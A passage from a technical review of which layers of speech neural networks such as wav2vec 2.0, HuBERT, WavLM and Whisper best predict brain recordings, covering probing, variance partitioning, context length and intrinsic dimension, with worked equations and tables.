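Recordings from small groups of neurons suggest that the best-predicting layers are mixed at this finer scale too. In *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025) played English sentences to three squirrel monkeys and counted the electrical spikes of neurons near each electrode contact in 50 ms steps. They predicted these counts from the layers of six speech networks, including Whisper and a version of wav2vec 2.0 further trained on transcripts. Predictions typically improved with depth until about the middle of a network. Neurons outside primary auditory cortex tended to be best predicted by deeper layers, but recording sites varied so much that a site's location was a poor guide to its best layer.

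fMRI would not show this variation, because each voxel averages over many neurons. Because the monkeys did not understand the sentences, at least part of the difference between primary and non-primary cortex must come from general auditory processing. A deep layer's match with a non-primary area is therefore not by itself evidence that the layer represents language.

The studies disagree most about primary auditory cortex. It leaned towards lower layers in Vaidya and colleagues' relative map, matched middle stages in Tuckute and colleagues' comparison, and showed no preference in Li and colleagues' recordings. In all three, deep layers have less of an advantage there than in other areas, or none. The evidence is much more consistent for the STG and language areas, which middle or later layers predict better than the earliest ones do.

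Such differences matter for EEG because a scalp electrode adds the areas together. Suppose that areas $A$ and $B$ both contribute to an electrode, and that the parts of their responses that a layer can predict are uncorrelated. Leaving aside noise, the variance that layer $l$ explains at the electrode is

$$R^2_{\text{scalp}}(l) = w\,R^2_A(l) + (1-w)\,R^2_B(l)$$

where $w$ is area $A$'s share of the signal's variance. Say layers 1 and 9 explain 4% and 3% of the variance in $A$, and 1% and 3% in $B$. If both areas contribute equally, layer 9 wins at the scalp, with 3% against 2.5%. If 80% of the variance comes from $A$, layer 1 wins, with 3.4% against 3%. The best layer for EEG can therefore change with the listening task, the frequency filter or the position of the electrodes, even if every area keeps the same layer profile.

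## What information in the layers drives the predictions?

Most of the prediction comes from properties of speech that researchers can already measure, such as its sound spectrum, its phonemes and the grammar of its words. Acoustic properties matter most in the early layers, while phonemes and words matter more in later layers. Researchers disagree about whether the layers also predict the brain's response to meaning.

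### What each layer contains

Researchers can examine a layer without any brain recordings by testing how well its numbers match known properties of the speech, a method called probing. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, did this for wav2vec 2.0, mainly with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Given two sets of measurements $X$ and $Y$, such as a layer's features and a spectrogram, CCA looks for the weighted sum of each set that makes the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

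$$(v, w) = \arg\max_{v,w}\ \mathrm{corr}(v^\top X,\ w^\top Y)$$

It then finds more pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The final score is a weighted average of all these correlations, with a maximum of 1.

The last convolutional layers and the first transformer layers were the most similar to a spectrogram. In the 12-layer base model, information about phonemes peaked around layers 6 and 7, and information about which word the speaker was saying followed a similar curve. Layers 7 and 8 were the most similar to GloVe, which represents each word by numbers learned from the words that appear near it in text. Words with related meanings have similar GloVe numbers, so Pasad and colleagues used GloVe as a measure of meaning.

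With depth, the layers became less similar to their input, the convolutional output, but after the middle layers the similarity partly recovered. Pasad and colleagues attribute this recovery to the training task, which requires the final layers to pick out the hidden sound itself.

The last two layers often broke this trend, but only when the network received complete audio. When parts of the speech were hidden and only those parts were analyzed, the irregularity disappeared, and the two layers contained more information about phonemes and words. Training only scores the network's output for hidden frames, whereas brain studies normally use complete audio. A low prediction score at the end of wav2vec 2.0 may therefore partly result from using these layers in a way they were not trained for.

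The evidence for word meaning is weaker than the evidence for phonemes. The 2021 study calculated its CCA scores on the same data it used to find the weighted sums, which makes the scores too high. A separate test compared distances between words in the network with people's judgements of how similar the words are. Layer 15, the best layer of a 24-layer model, matched these judgements better than measures based only on spelling or sound, but worse than models trained to represent meaning.

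Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, extended the work to 11 models, used separate test data, and found similar results for wav2vec 2.0. In HuBERT and WavLM, information about phonemes and words was concentrated in higher layers, and the return towards the input was weaker. In a network with random weights, the representations changed little from layer to layer, so the architecture alone does not produce these patterns.

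Later work shows that the order from sound to words does not hold in every model. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* examined models trained on Dutch. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, acoustic, phonetic and syllable information peaked one after another, then word and syntactic information peaked together at layer 7. In second-round HuBERT, information about phonemes, syllables and the forms of words stayed high into the final layers, while more abstract information peaked in earlier layers. The title of *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) also attributes the difference between the two models to HuBERT's repeated rounds of training.

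The probing results fit some of the EEG results. In Anderson and colleagues' data, wav2vec 2.0 predicted EEG best at layer 7, close to its peaks for phonemes and words, and HuBERT predicted it best later, at layer 9. The peak at HuBERT's layer 5 in Alickovic and colleagues' results fits less well.

Probing measures how easily a simple method can read information from particular frames. Everything in a layer comes from the audio, so a deeper layer cannot contain more information about the recording as a whole than an earlier one. But self-attention moves information between frames, so a frame in the middle of a word can gain information about the rest of the word, which makes the word easier to identify from that frame. Information that seems to disappear from a frame may have moved to others.

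### Neighbouring layers are similar

*How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) compared each pair of layers within wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM models fine-tuned to recognise 35 spoken words. One measure counted how many of a recording's eight nearest neighbours in one layer were also among its nearest neighbours in the other. In every model, the layers formed two blocks of similar layers. The first covered about two-thirds to three-quarters of the network, and the second usually covered the last four or five layers.

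They then deleted layers and joined the remaining ones without retraining. The models kept 95% of their original accuracy after losing up to about 40% of their layers, as long as part of each block remained. The task was easy, since each recording was a one-second clip of a single word. Following a story probably requires more of the network, and a layer that isn't needed to recognise words could still help predict brain activity.

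Dorszewski, Tětková and Hansen (2024), in *Convexity Based Pruning of Speech Representation Models*, used a different measure on models without the further training. They linked each recording to its ten nearest neighbours in a layer and found the shortest path along these links between two recordings of the same word. The convexity score is the average proportion of recordings along such paths that are also of that word. A high score means that recordings of a word form a connected region with few other words in between. (This is different from intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent directions a layer's representations vary along.)

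In the base version of wav2vec 2.0, the score for words rose until layer 8 and then fell back to the level of the early layers. In HuBERT and WavLM, it generally kept rising but gained little after layer 8. Dorszewski and colleagues removed the last four layers of each 12-layer model and trained the rest to recognise words. The shortened wav2vec 2.0 was 98.4% accurate, compared with 98.3% for the full model, and the other base models lost at most one percentage point.

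This similarity limits what we can learn from which layer predicts best. If one layer's features were an exact, reversible linear transformation of another's, an ordinary regression without a penalty would make identical predictions from both. Neighbouring layers are not that similar in practice, but their scores should still be close. A difference in score between the start and the middle of a network is therefore more informative than one between layers 7 and 9, which means little without a direct test.

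### From a layer's content to its predictions

A layer can contain information that does not contribute to its prediction score. The early layers, for example, contain a lot of information about who is speaking. Using only the first two layers of the base models, Dorszewski and colleagues could identify 388 speakers, and three of the four shortened models were more accurate than the full versions. But in an experiment with a single audiobook narrator, the speaker's identity never changes, so it cannot predict changes in brain activity.

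A layer can predict brain activity through simple information, such as whether the audio contains speech or a pause. Both the layer and the brain respond differently to the two, so this difference could account for much of the layer's prediction score even if the layer also represents grammar.

Variance partitioning can measure this overlap. If $R^2_A$, $R^2_B$ and $R^2_{A,B}$ are the proportions of variance that feature sets $A$ and $B$ explain on their own and together, then

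$$R^2_{\text{unique}(A)} = R^2_{A,B} - R^2_B, \qquad R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{A,B}$$

Suppose a layer explains 5% of the variance in a brain recording, a set of acoustic features explains 4.5%, and the two together explain 5.5%. The shared part is 5 + 4.5 − 5.5 = 4%. The layer explains 5.5 − 4.5 = 1% that the acoustic features don't, and the acoustic features explain 5.5 − 5 = 0.5% that the layer doesn't.

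The shared part is 80% of what the layer explains (4 out of 5), so most of the layer's score could come from acoustics. It is also 89% of what the acoustic features explain (4 out of 4.5), so the layer captures most of the acoustic information that predicts brain responses. One percentage can rise from one layer to the next while the other falls.

Errors in the regression can make the shared part look too large, because the joint model has the most weights and is the hardest to estimate. If it reached 5.2% instead of 5.5%, the shared part would rise to 4.3% and the layer's unique part would fall to 0.7%, even though the layer had not changed.

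### Which features account for the predictions?

In *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Explain and Enhance the Brain Encoding Performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) applied variance partitioning to the podcast recordings that Ciferri and colleagues also used, with nine patients and 1,268 usable electrodes. They predicted the same fast brain activity, at four time points a second, from large versions of Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM. Before running the networks, they cut the podcast into five six-minute parts so that no context window could extend from the training data into the test data.

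They compared the layers with six sets of features whose content is known:

- the sound spectrum over the previous half second
- filters that measure how the energy changes over time and frequency
- the probability that someone is speaking
- the phonemes
- the grammatical role of each word
- the meaning of each word, based on GPT-4's answers to 56 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it involves a physical action

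Together, the six feature sets accounted for more than 95% of the variance that the earliest layers explained and more than 75% for the last layers. The sets include grammar and meaning, so these figures do not mean that sound alone accounts for the predictions.

The exact percentages depend on the method. Shimizu and colleagues represented each quarter of a second by the layer's last 20 ms frame. When they averaged the frames instead, the layers predicted brain activity slightly better. At the layers used for this check, the share accounted for by the known features fell from 79% to 73% for Whisper, from 85% to 80% for HuBERT and from 81% to 76% for WavLM.

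They also calculated the share of each feature set's explained variance that the layers could account for. For the sound spectrum, this share was highest in early layers. For phonemes, it rose steeply after the first few layers and then stayed high, while for grammar and meaning it rose more gradually and peaked later. The last two columns of the table give average prediction scores.

| Model | Spectrum share, highest | Spectrum share, lowest in later layers | Phoneme share, highest | Score, best layer alone | Score, best layer plus known features |
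|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 0.90 (layer 0) | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| WavLM | 0.80 (layer 0) | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.073 | 0.085 |
| Whisper | 0.79 (layer 5) | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.073 | 0.085 |

The average scores are low because most electrodes were outside the areas that respond to speech. The best electrodes in the STG reached about 0.7.

Deeper layers thus lose some of the acoustic information that predicts brain activity as they gain information about phonemes and words, so adding the known features improves predictions from even the best layer. Adding layer 0 to the best layer helped much less, raising the score by 0.001 to 0.003.

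Shimizu and colleagues corrected the phoneme shares for whether anyone was speaking, but not for the sound spectrum. Different phonemes sound different, so acoustics also explain some of the variance that phonemes explain. The shares therefore do not show that the layers predict a response to phonemes themselves.

### Fine detail and longer stretches of sound

The spectrum share fell only a little in Whisper and WavLM, although earlier probing had found that deep layers lose acoustic detail. To find out why, Shimizu and colleagues repeated the analysis with spectrograms covering 0.05 to 0.5 seconds. In Whisper, the variance shared with the shortest spectrogram fell steadily with depth, but deeper layers gained information about longer stretches of sound, which partly made up for the loss.

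With the half-second spectrogram, the shared variance fell with depth on Heschl's gyrus, where the primary auditory cortex lies, but rose in the STG until about layer 16 of 32. Neurons in the primary auditory cortex combine sound over shorter periods than those in the STG, so they may depend more on the fine detail that deep layers lose. This could help explain why deep layers have a clearer advantage in the STG.

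HuBERT already combined sound over a long period at layer 0. Shimizu and colleagues suggest that the wide convolution before the first transformer block causes this. A high score at layer 0 is therefore not evidence that the brain response depends only on the sound at that moment.

How much this difference between layers matters probably depends on the regression. Shimizu and colleagues mention no time lags in theirs, so for each prediction, any information about the recent past had to be in a single frame of the layer's output. In an EEG study that uses a TRF with lags up to 750 ms, even a layer that represents only the current sound can contribute information about that whole period. Deep layers' longer memory should therefore help less in such a study.

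### What Whisper contributes to EEG predictions

Anderson and colleagues ran several tests of what makes Whisper-base's last layer predict EEG so well. Adding the spectrogram that Whisper receives as input did not improve predictions from any of its transformer layers. Adding the loudness envelope did improve the last layer's predictions. So did adding surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, mainly at electrodes over the centre and back of the head. The last layer therefore did not capture everything about the sound or about how expected each word was.

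They then combined Whisper with the text model GPT-2. GPT-2 improved the predictions from Whisper's input layer and first four transformer layers, but not those from layers 5 and 6, so Whisper's last two layers seem to contain most of the information in GPT-2 that helps predict EEG. Some of that information may be quite simple. Shimizu and colleagues cite work in which basic properties, such as the number of words per second, explained most of a larger GPT-2 model's match with the brain.

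Anderson and colleagues also tested whether the last layer predicts EEG only because it identifies words. They replaced the frames within each word with their average, which kept differences between words but removed changes within them. The score of a regression that also included the envelope and surprisal fell from 0.059 to 0.056. They also shuffled the frames within each word 20 times. In 13 of the 19 listeners, the original order predicted EEG better than every shuffled version, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. The EEG prediction therefore also depends on how the sound develops within words.

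### Do speech models predict responses to meaning?

In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that semantic information in the layers drives the predictions. They used fMRI recordings of six people who listened to and read the same stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. The speech models were wav2vec 2.0 base and Whisper-small.

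Instead of partitioning variance, they removed features from the layers. If $W$ is a layer's output and $L$ a set of low-level features, such as the number of letters or a spectrogram, a ridge regression finds the weights $\theta$ that best predict $W$ from $L$. Subtracting this prediction leaves the residual

$$W_{\text{res}} = W - L\theta$$

They then predicted the fMRI responses from the residual. In the language areas beyond auditory cortex, the speech models' scores fell to chance, while three text models, including GPT-2, kept most of their scores. The recordings therefore contained a response to language that low-level features could not explain and that the speech models failed to predict.

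Removing a set of 108 phonological features, which summarise properties such as whether the sounds are vowels or consonants, had a particularly large effect. Removing them from wav2vec 2.0 reduced the correlation in the late language areas by 80 to 100%. An 80% fall in correlation leaves 0.2² = 4% of the original explained variance. The removal is unlikely to have destroyed unrelated information by overfitting, because the training data contained 3,737 scans, about 35 per feature.

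Shimizu and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the models represent some of the meaning that matters to the brain, but far from all of it. In part of the inferior frontal gyrus, they measured the variance that their meaning features explained but the other five feature sets did not. The best layer of Whisper accounted for 44% of this variance, compared with 39% for WavLM and 37% for HuBERT. After they also controlled for how common and how predictable each word was, the figures fell to 40%, 32% and 28%.

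The two methods are closely related. With unlimited data and ordinary least squares,

$$R^2_{W_{\text{res}}} = R^2_{L,W} - R^2_L$$

because the residual is uncorrelated with the removed features, and the variance each explains adds up to that of the joint model. The right-hand side is the layer's unique part in variance partitioning. In the example with 5%, 4.5% and 5.5%, the residual would explain 1% of the variance. Its correlation with the brain would be 0.10, compared with 0.22 for the complete layer. The choice of method is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

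Model size is a more likely reason. Shimizu and colleagues found that the share of meaning-related variance increased with model size and depth, and was minimal in the middle layers of Whisper-small. Oota and colleagues used only small models and averaged their main results over all layers, which would dilute an effect limited to the last layers. Audio length matters less here, since Oota and colleagues got the same result with windows of 16, 32 and 64 seconds as with the two-second clips they mainly used.

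The choice of low-level features also matters. The features that Oota and colleagues removed include pairs of neighbouring phonemes, and many short words consist of a single pair. Removing these pairs lowered even the score of BERT, a text model, by 20 to 40% in the late language areas. So removing them can take away information about words as well as sound. Shimizu and colleagues' meaning features may also overlap with some other property of the words that the researchers did not control for.

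The recordings differ too. Each fMRI scan covers about two seconds, or several words, while Shimizu and colleagues predicted activity four times a second. They used only one 30-minute podcast, and their main test for meaning compared electrodes rather than patients, so it gives little evidence of how common the effect is among people. Testing large models on Oota and colleagues' recordings, one layer at a time, would show whether model size is the main reason. Brain-tuning, which trains a speech model further on brain recordings, may also strengthen the model's match with language areas.

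The studies' findings also seem to conflict on early auditory cortex. Oota and colleagues found that the speech models still predicted it well after low-level features were removed, and concluded that the models capture something beyond those features. But they removed one set of features at a time and averaged the results, while Shimizu and colleagues combined all their sets in one regression. The predictions that remain after removing the spectrogram may therefore rely on phonemes, and vice versa. The removal is also linear, as Oota and colleagues acknowledge, so a layer can still contain non-linear combinations of the removed features.

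### How much context helps?

If a layer's predictions improve when the network receives more audio, the layer must be using information from further back in the speech. Whisper's last layer predicted Anderson and colleagues' EEG data significantly better with ten seconds of audio than with any window shorter than five seconds. The researchers took this as evidence that EEG mainly reflects speech in the context of the last 5 to 10 seconds, or 10 to 30 words.

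These results do not establish what the additional context provides. It could help the network predict the next word or adjust to the speaker's pitch or accent. Adjusting to the voice would improve the features, but that improvement would be unrelated to how long the listener's brain keeps track of the words.

Shimizu and colleagues question the conclusion about the brain because the best window length depends on the network. In their ECoG data, it was 30 seconds for Whisper and HuBERT but 5 seconds for WavLM. All three predicted the same brain activity, so the difference cannot come from the brain. Whisper was trained on inputs of exactly 30 seconds, which may make its features less reliable for much shorter clips.

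The features used for comparison can also affect the result. In Shimizu and colleagues' test for meaning, HuBERT and WavLM improved until the context reached about five seconds. The meaning features covered at most about 4.75 seconds, so earlier audio could add little.

Comparing brain areas with the same network gives better evidence about the brain's own time span. When the half-second spectrogram overlaps less with Whisper's deep layers in Heschl's gyrus but more in the STG, the difference cannot come from Whisper alone, because its features are identical for both areas. So far, such evidence covers time spans of up to half a second, much shorter than the 5 to 10 seconds that Anderson and colleagues proposed for EEG. Repeating their EEG analysis with HuBERT and WavLM would show whether the same window is best for those networks too.

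## Why do early layers predict better than late ones in some studies?

Early layers can predict better when the EEG mainly reflects the sound of the speech, or when the late layers contain little of the information about words that affects the listener's brain response. This is clearest when the listener ignores the speech or the network was trained on too few hours of speech. In Alickovic and colleagues' Danish experiment, the early layers of the English-trained HuBERT model predicted slightly better than the late ones, but this result is harder to explain because the experiment combined several possible causes.

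### An illustration with two brain responses

Suppose the EEG contains a response to the sound of speech and a response to its words. The acoustic response makes up a share $A$ of the variance in the recording, the lexical response makes up a share $B$, and the two are uncorrelated. If a layer can predict a fraction $p$ of the acoustic response and a fraction $q$ of the lexical response, its prediction score $r$ is given by

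$$r^2 = Ap + Bq$$

The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the trade-off. $A$ is 0.0025 throughout, which gives scores similar to those in real EEG studies.

| Layer | $p$ | $q$ | Score if $B$ = 0.0005 | Score if $B$ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| Late | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.057 |

With these fractions, the early layer predicts better than the late one when the acoustic response is more than about 2.3 times as large as the lexical response. Below that ratio, the late layer predicts better.

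Five explanations for an early-layer advantage concern different parts of this formula. Slow EEG may contain much more acoustic than lexical activity. Late layers may have lost acoustic detail, which lowers their $p$. Unsuitable training may also have left them with a low $q$. A listener who ignores the speech may have almost no lexical response, so that $B$ is close to zero. Finally, the regression may fail to recover everything a layer contains, making the measured score lower than the formula implies.

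### Does slow EEG mainly follow the sound?

Most EEG studies of speech use activity below about 10 Hz. If this activity mainly follows the loudness of speech and the moments when sounds begin, simple acoustic features should predict it about as well as linguistic ones do.

In *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, Daube, Ince and Gross (2019) predicted the MEG responses of 24 people listening to a one-hour story. They started with a spectrogram of 31 frequency bands and added features that describe how a speaker produces each phoneme. This raised the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by 0.009. Marking only when each phoneme began raised it by 0.008, so the identity of the phonemes hardly mattered. Increases in energy within each band, calculated directly from the sound, raised the correlation by 0.007 more than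 the phoneme features did. They replicated their results in EEG.

Other experiments also suggest that acoustic responses are large. In a 2020 MEG study, *Neural speech restoration at the cocktail party*, energy and onsets in eight frequency bands each improved predictions of the response to clear speech. *General Auditory and Speech-Specific Contributions to Cortical Envelope Tracking* (2022) used artificial sounds that combined the loudness pattern of one utterance with the content of another. Brain activity followed the loudness pattern, and how closely it did so was related to the speech's intelligibility. The researchers concluded that general auditory processing accounts for a large part of the response, with a smaller contribution from neurons tuned to speech.

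The acoustic response is therefore probably large, but it gives early layers an advantage only if later ones have lost acoustic information that the EEG reflects. If $p$ were the same for every layer, the acoustic response would add the same amount to every layer's $r^2$. Many layers may represent energy and onsets well, because these are simple properties of the sound.

Anderson and colleagues' results also count against a purely acoustic explanation. They used slow EEG too, but deeper layers predicted it better. The last layer of Whisper-base predicted best at every electrode, including those on both sides of the head that researchers usually associate with acoustic processing.

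Onsets can also make a deep layer look more linguistic than it is. *Eelbrain, a Python toolkit for time-continuous analysis with temporal response functions* (2023) describes them as a critical potential confound for higher-level features. Anderson and colleagues reduced this risk by including increases in loudness among their envelope features, and Whisper's last layer still improved the predictions.

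### Do late layers lose useful information?

The last layers of a network have to produce what its training task requires, which may differ from what predicts brain activity. If this explains the drop in prediction accuracy in late layers, changing the training task should change the drop, and adding the information those layers lack to the regression should reduce it.

Muscle recordings also suggest that the training task matters. *emg2speech* (2025) used a linear model to predict features of muscle activity during speech from the layers of several self-supervised models, with correlations of up to 0.85. In versions further trained to transcribe speech, the correlation fell sharply in the upper layers, which the researchers attribute to the new task. Training on a different task can also remove a drop in the late layers. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages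 in the Brain* further trained models on fMRI recordings, and their late layers became the best predictors of late language areas.

Shimizu and colleagues predicted ECoG from the layers of HuBERT and WavLM, with and without known speech features in the regression. Without these features, predictions got worse towards the end of each network. Adding them made this decline much smaller, and the variance that only the network could explain rose with depth or stayed high. The late layers thus seem to lose mainly information that simpler features can supply.

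The added features described phonemes, grammar and meaning as well as sound, so this test does not show that all the missing information was acoustic. But Shimizu and colleagues' variance partitioning suggests that late layers lose fine acoustic detail.

Anderson and colleagues instead attribute the drop in prediction accuracy in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to a loss of information about words. This could explain why the last layers do worse than the middle ones, but not why an early layer would do better than a middle one, because the early layer has less information about words than the middle one. For the early layer to do better, the middle layer must have lost acoustic information.

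Neither loss alone can explain why the best layer of the same network would differ between experiments. The network's weights stay the same, so something about the speech, the listeners or the analysis must differ.

### Training language and amount of speech

A network trained on another language should still have useful early layers, because languages share many acoustic properties. Its late layers are more likely to be less useful, since they depend more on the sounds and words of the training language. Too little training should also harm the late layers most.

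The Danish-trained HuBERT model, which learned from about 65 hours of speech instead of 960, fits this prediction. It explained 47% as much of the variance in the EEG as the English-trained model at layer 1, but only 9% as much at layer 12.

The amount of training speech probably mattered more than its language, since the English-trained model predicted the Danish listeners' EEG better at both layers. The language mismatch could still have lowered the scores of the English-trained model's late layers. Testing this would require a model trained on a similar amount of Danish speech.

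The two teams may also have used different versions of HuBERT. Alickovic and colleagues list the training labels of their English model as 100 clusters of MFCCs, which matches HuBERT's first training round. The published base model that Anderson and colleagues used comes from the second round. But Alickovic and colleagues also call their model the original base version, so their list may be incomplete.

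An earlier peak would be less surprising if it came from a first-round model, because the second-round model is the one that keeps information about phonemes and word forms into its final layers.

### Ignored speech and competing voices

The brain still responds to the sound of a voice that the listener ignores. *Neural speech restoration at the cocktail party* reports that the auditory cortex recovers masked speech from both ignored and attended speakers. But the usual response to unexpected words disappears when the listener ignores the speaker. In the illustration, $B$ then falls to zero and the score depends only on $p$. With $A$ = 0.0025, the early layer scores 0.047 and the late layer 0.039.

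Anderson and colleagues found this kind of reversal with Whisper, although they had expected the slope only to flatten. As the illustration shows, the slope could become negative because, once the lexical response is gone, any loss of acoustic information in the late layers puts them at a disadvantage. When they combined Whisper's last layer with the envelope features and surprisal, only the envelope features contributed uniquely to predicting responses to ignored speech.

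This is the best-controlled evidence for any of the five explanations, but it does not directly explain the Danish result, which concerns the attended voice.

A competing voice could also weaken the response to an attended story by making the words harder to follow. Following the story may have been especially hard for the Danish listeners, who heard eight blocks of four one-minute trials, with a cue before each block telling them which speaker and side to attend to. Anderson and colleagues' listeners followed the same story throughout. Frequent changes of story could reduce the response to words in context, although neither team tested this.

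Other results suggest that hearing speech in a mixture does not by itself favour early layers. With two speakers, Whisper's late layers still improved predictions for the attended story beyond the envelope features, but its early layers no longer did. Luo and colleagues also found their closest match for speech in noise in a late layer, though the noise and the video may account for much of this result.

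### Does the regression favour some layers?

Two layers can contain equally useful information and still get different scores, because the regression has to estimate their weights from limited data. Let $S = Ap + Bq$ be the share of variance that a layer could explain with unlimited data. With $k$ weights, $n$ independent time points and ordinary least squares, the expected score on new data is roughly

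$$r^2 \approx \frac{S^2}{S + k/n}$$

The term $k/n$ is the variance that errors in the weights add to the prediction. For example, if $S$ is 0.004 and $n$ is 30,000, a layer with 50 weights scores 0.053 and one with 100 weights scores 0.047, even though both contain the same amount of useful information. This difference is larger than the gap between HuBERT's layers 5 and 12 in the Danish experiment.

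Ridge regression reduces the error by shrinking the weights. In that case, the effective number of weights is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2 + \lambda}$$

where $d_j^2$ measures how much the lagged features vary along direction $j$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights. At the same $\lambda$ and total variance, a layer that varies along many directions usually has a higher $k_{\text{eff}}$ than one that varies along only a few. The shrinkage also affects the part of the response that the layer can predict, so the first formula is only a rough guide for ridge regression.

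In the Danish data, adding the other acoustic features to the envelope features lowered the score by 0.004, the same as the gap between layers 5 and 12 of the English-trained HuBERT model. A difference in how hard the layers' weights are to estimate could therefore account for the whole gap.

Reducing the number of features does not fully solve the problem. Keeping a fixed number of principal components can discard more information from some layers than from others. Shimizu and colleagues instead kept enough components to retain 95% of each layer's variance, but then the number of weights to fit can differ between layers.

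Yang and colleagues found that the best layer of an audio language model depends on the measure of similarity. For sentences whose tone of voice they classified as negative, similarity to EEG fell on rank-based measures but rose on CKA and distance correlation. They did not test ridge regression.

Daube and colleagues chose the penalty and the range of time lags separately for each combination of feature set, listener and hemisphere, using data that did not contribute to the final score. This makes the comparison between feature sets fairer, but larger sets are still at a disadvantage because they have more weights to estimate.

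### Why middle layers often win

A middle layer can predict better than both early and late layers if it has gained information about words without losing much acoustic detail. In the illustration, a middle layer with $p$ = 0.8 and $q$ = 0.8 would score 0.049 when the lexical response is small and 0.060 when it is larger, higher than the early and late layers in both cases.

A middle layer's position alone doesn't determine whether it predicts best. A layer with values exactly halfway between those of the early and late layers, $p$ = 0.75 and $q$ = 0.55, would always score between them. For a middle layer to score higher than both, most of the gain in $q$ has to come before it or most of the loss in $p$ has to come after it.

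Shimizu and colleagues' results fit this pattern because information about phonemes rises soon after the first layers, while WavLM and Whisper lose only a little information about the sound spectrum. Vaidya and colleagues concluded that the upper-middle layers contain the most information about meaning and the lowest layers the most acoustic information.

### Intrinsic dimension and the best layers

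In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) propose that middle layers predict brain activity best because they contain the richest set of features, especially ones related to meaning. They measured richness by estimating each layer's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which its representations vary, even when those representations lie on a curved surface.

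For speech models, they used 10,000 audiobook clips of up to 20 seconds and took a layer's output for the last frame of each clip. Every clip is then a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Their estimator, GRIDE, compares the distances from a point to its neighbours. If $r_{i,k}$ is the distance from point $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, the estimator uses the ratio

$$\mu_i = \frac{r_{i,2k}}{r_{i,k}}$$

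When points are spread evenly over a surface with $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a given distance grows with that distance to the power of $d$. To include twice as many neighbours, the distance must grow by a factor of about $2^{1/d}$. This factor is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.07 in ten. The probability density of the ratio is

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{k-1}}{\mathrm{Beta}(k,k)\,\mu^{d(2k-1)+1}}$$

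where $\mathrm{Beta}(k,k)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The estimate is the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. For $k = 1$ and $N$ points, it has a simple form:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

Cheng and colleagues looked for a value of $k$ at which the estimate was stable. For the two WavLM models, they chose 2 for roughly the first third of the layers and 1 for the rest. A small $k$ makes the estimate more sensitive to noise, and using different values across layers could affect the comparison between early and later ones. When they halved or doubled $k$, the curves kept their general shape, but the peak for the 12-layer WavLM-base-plus moved from layer 9 to layer 8 or 6.

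Cheng and colleagues compared these estimates with fMRI scores from three people, who had each listened to about 20 hours of stories, and with the podcast ECoG recordings from nine patients. They did this for six text models and three speech models. They also measured each layer's error in predicting the next word, using a linear mapping from the layer to a vocabulary. If the layers that best predict words also best predict brain activity, this error should correlate strongly and negatively with the brain scores.

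| Models | Intrinsic dimension and fMRI score | Intrinsic dimension and ECoG score | Word prediction error and fMRI score | Word prediction error and ECoG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.72 | 0.43 | −0.53 | 0.21 |
| Six text models | 0.88 | 0.83 | −0.63 | −0.31 |
| Three speech models | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Whisper-large encoder | 0.97 | 0.64 | −0.98 | −0.64 |
| WavLM-large | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
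| WavLM-base-plus | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.85 | −0.09 |

The values are rank correlations across layers. Across all models, intrinsic dimension was more closely related to the brain scores than prediction error was. In a joint analysis of the fMRI scores, a one-standard-deviation increase in intrinsic dimension went with a 0.63-standard-deviation increase in the score, while prediction error had almost no effect. For ECoG, the effects were 0.97 for intrinsic dimension and 0.26 for prediction error.

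The evidence is much weaker for speech models than for text models. Neighbouring layers of a network are similar, so two smooth curves that peak in the same region can correlate strongly even when the layers provide little independent evidence. Because neither WavLM nor Whisper's encoder learns to predict the next word directly, the comparison does not test whether brain scores depend on how well a layer performs its network's own training task.

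Middle layers do not predict brain responses best in every speech model. In Whisper-large's encoder, intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 30 of 32, and the last layer predicted fMRI best. Anderson and colleagues also found a late peak in smaller versions of Whisper.

A high intrinsic dimension is not enough for features to predict brain responses well. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving each word a random vector and transforming it with random projections and sine waves to create feature sets with different intrinsic dimensions. The fMRI score rose with intrinsic dimension but levelled off at about 0.04, while trained-network layers with a lower intrinsic dimension scored above 0.1. The researchers conclude that high intrinsic dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language. In one text model, the peaks in intrinsic dimension and brain scores also developed together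 during training, so the architecture alone does not produce them.

The researchers then trained WavLM-base-plus further to predict fMRI responses from its layer 9, separately for each of the three people. This raised the brain scores, the intrinsic dimension and the amount of information about word meaning. As a control, they trained the same layer to match the representations of Llama-3-8B, a text model. Brain scores and information about meaning also rose, but intrinsic dimension did not. A layer can therefore predict the brain better without a rise in intrinsic dimension. Information about meaning increased in both cases, so it is a better candidate for the cause, though the experiment did not vary it alone.

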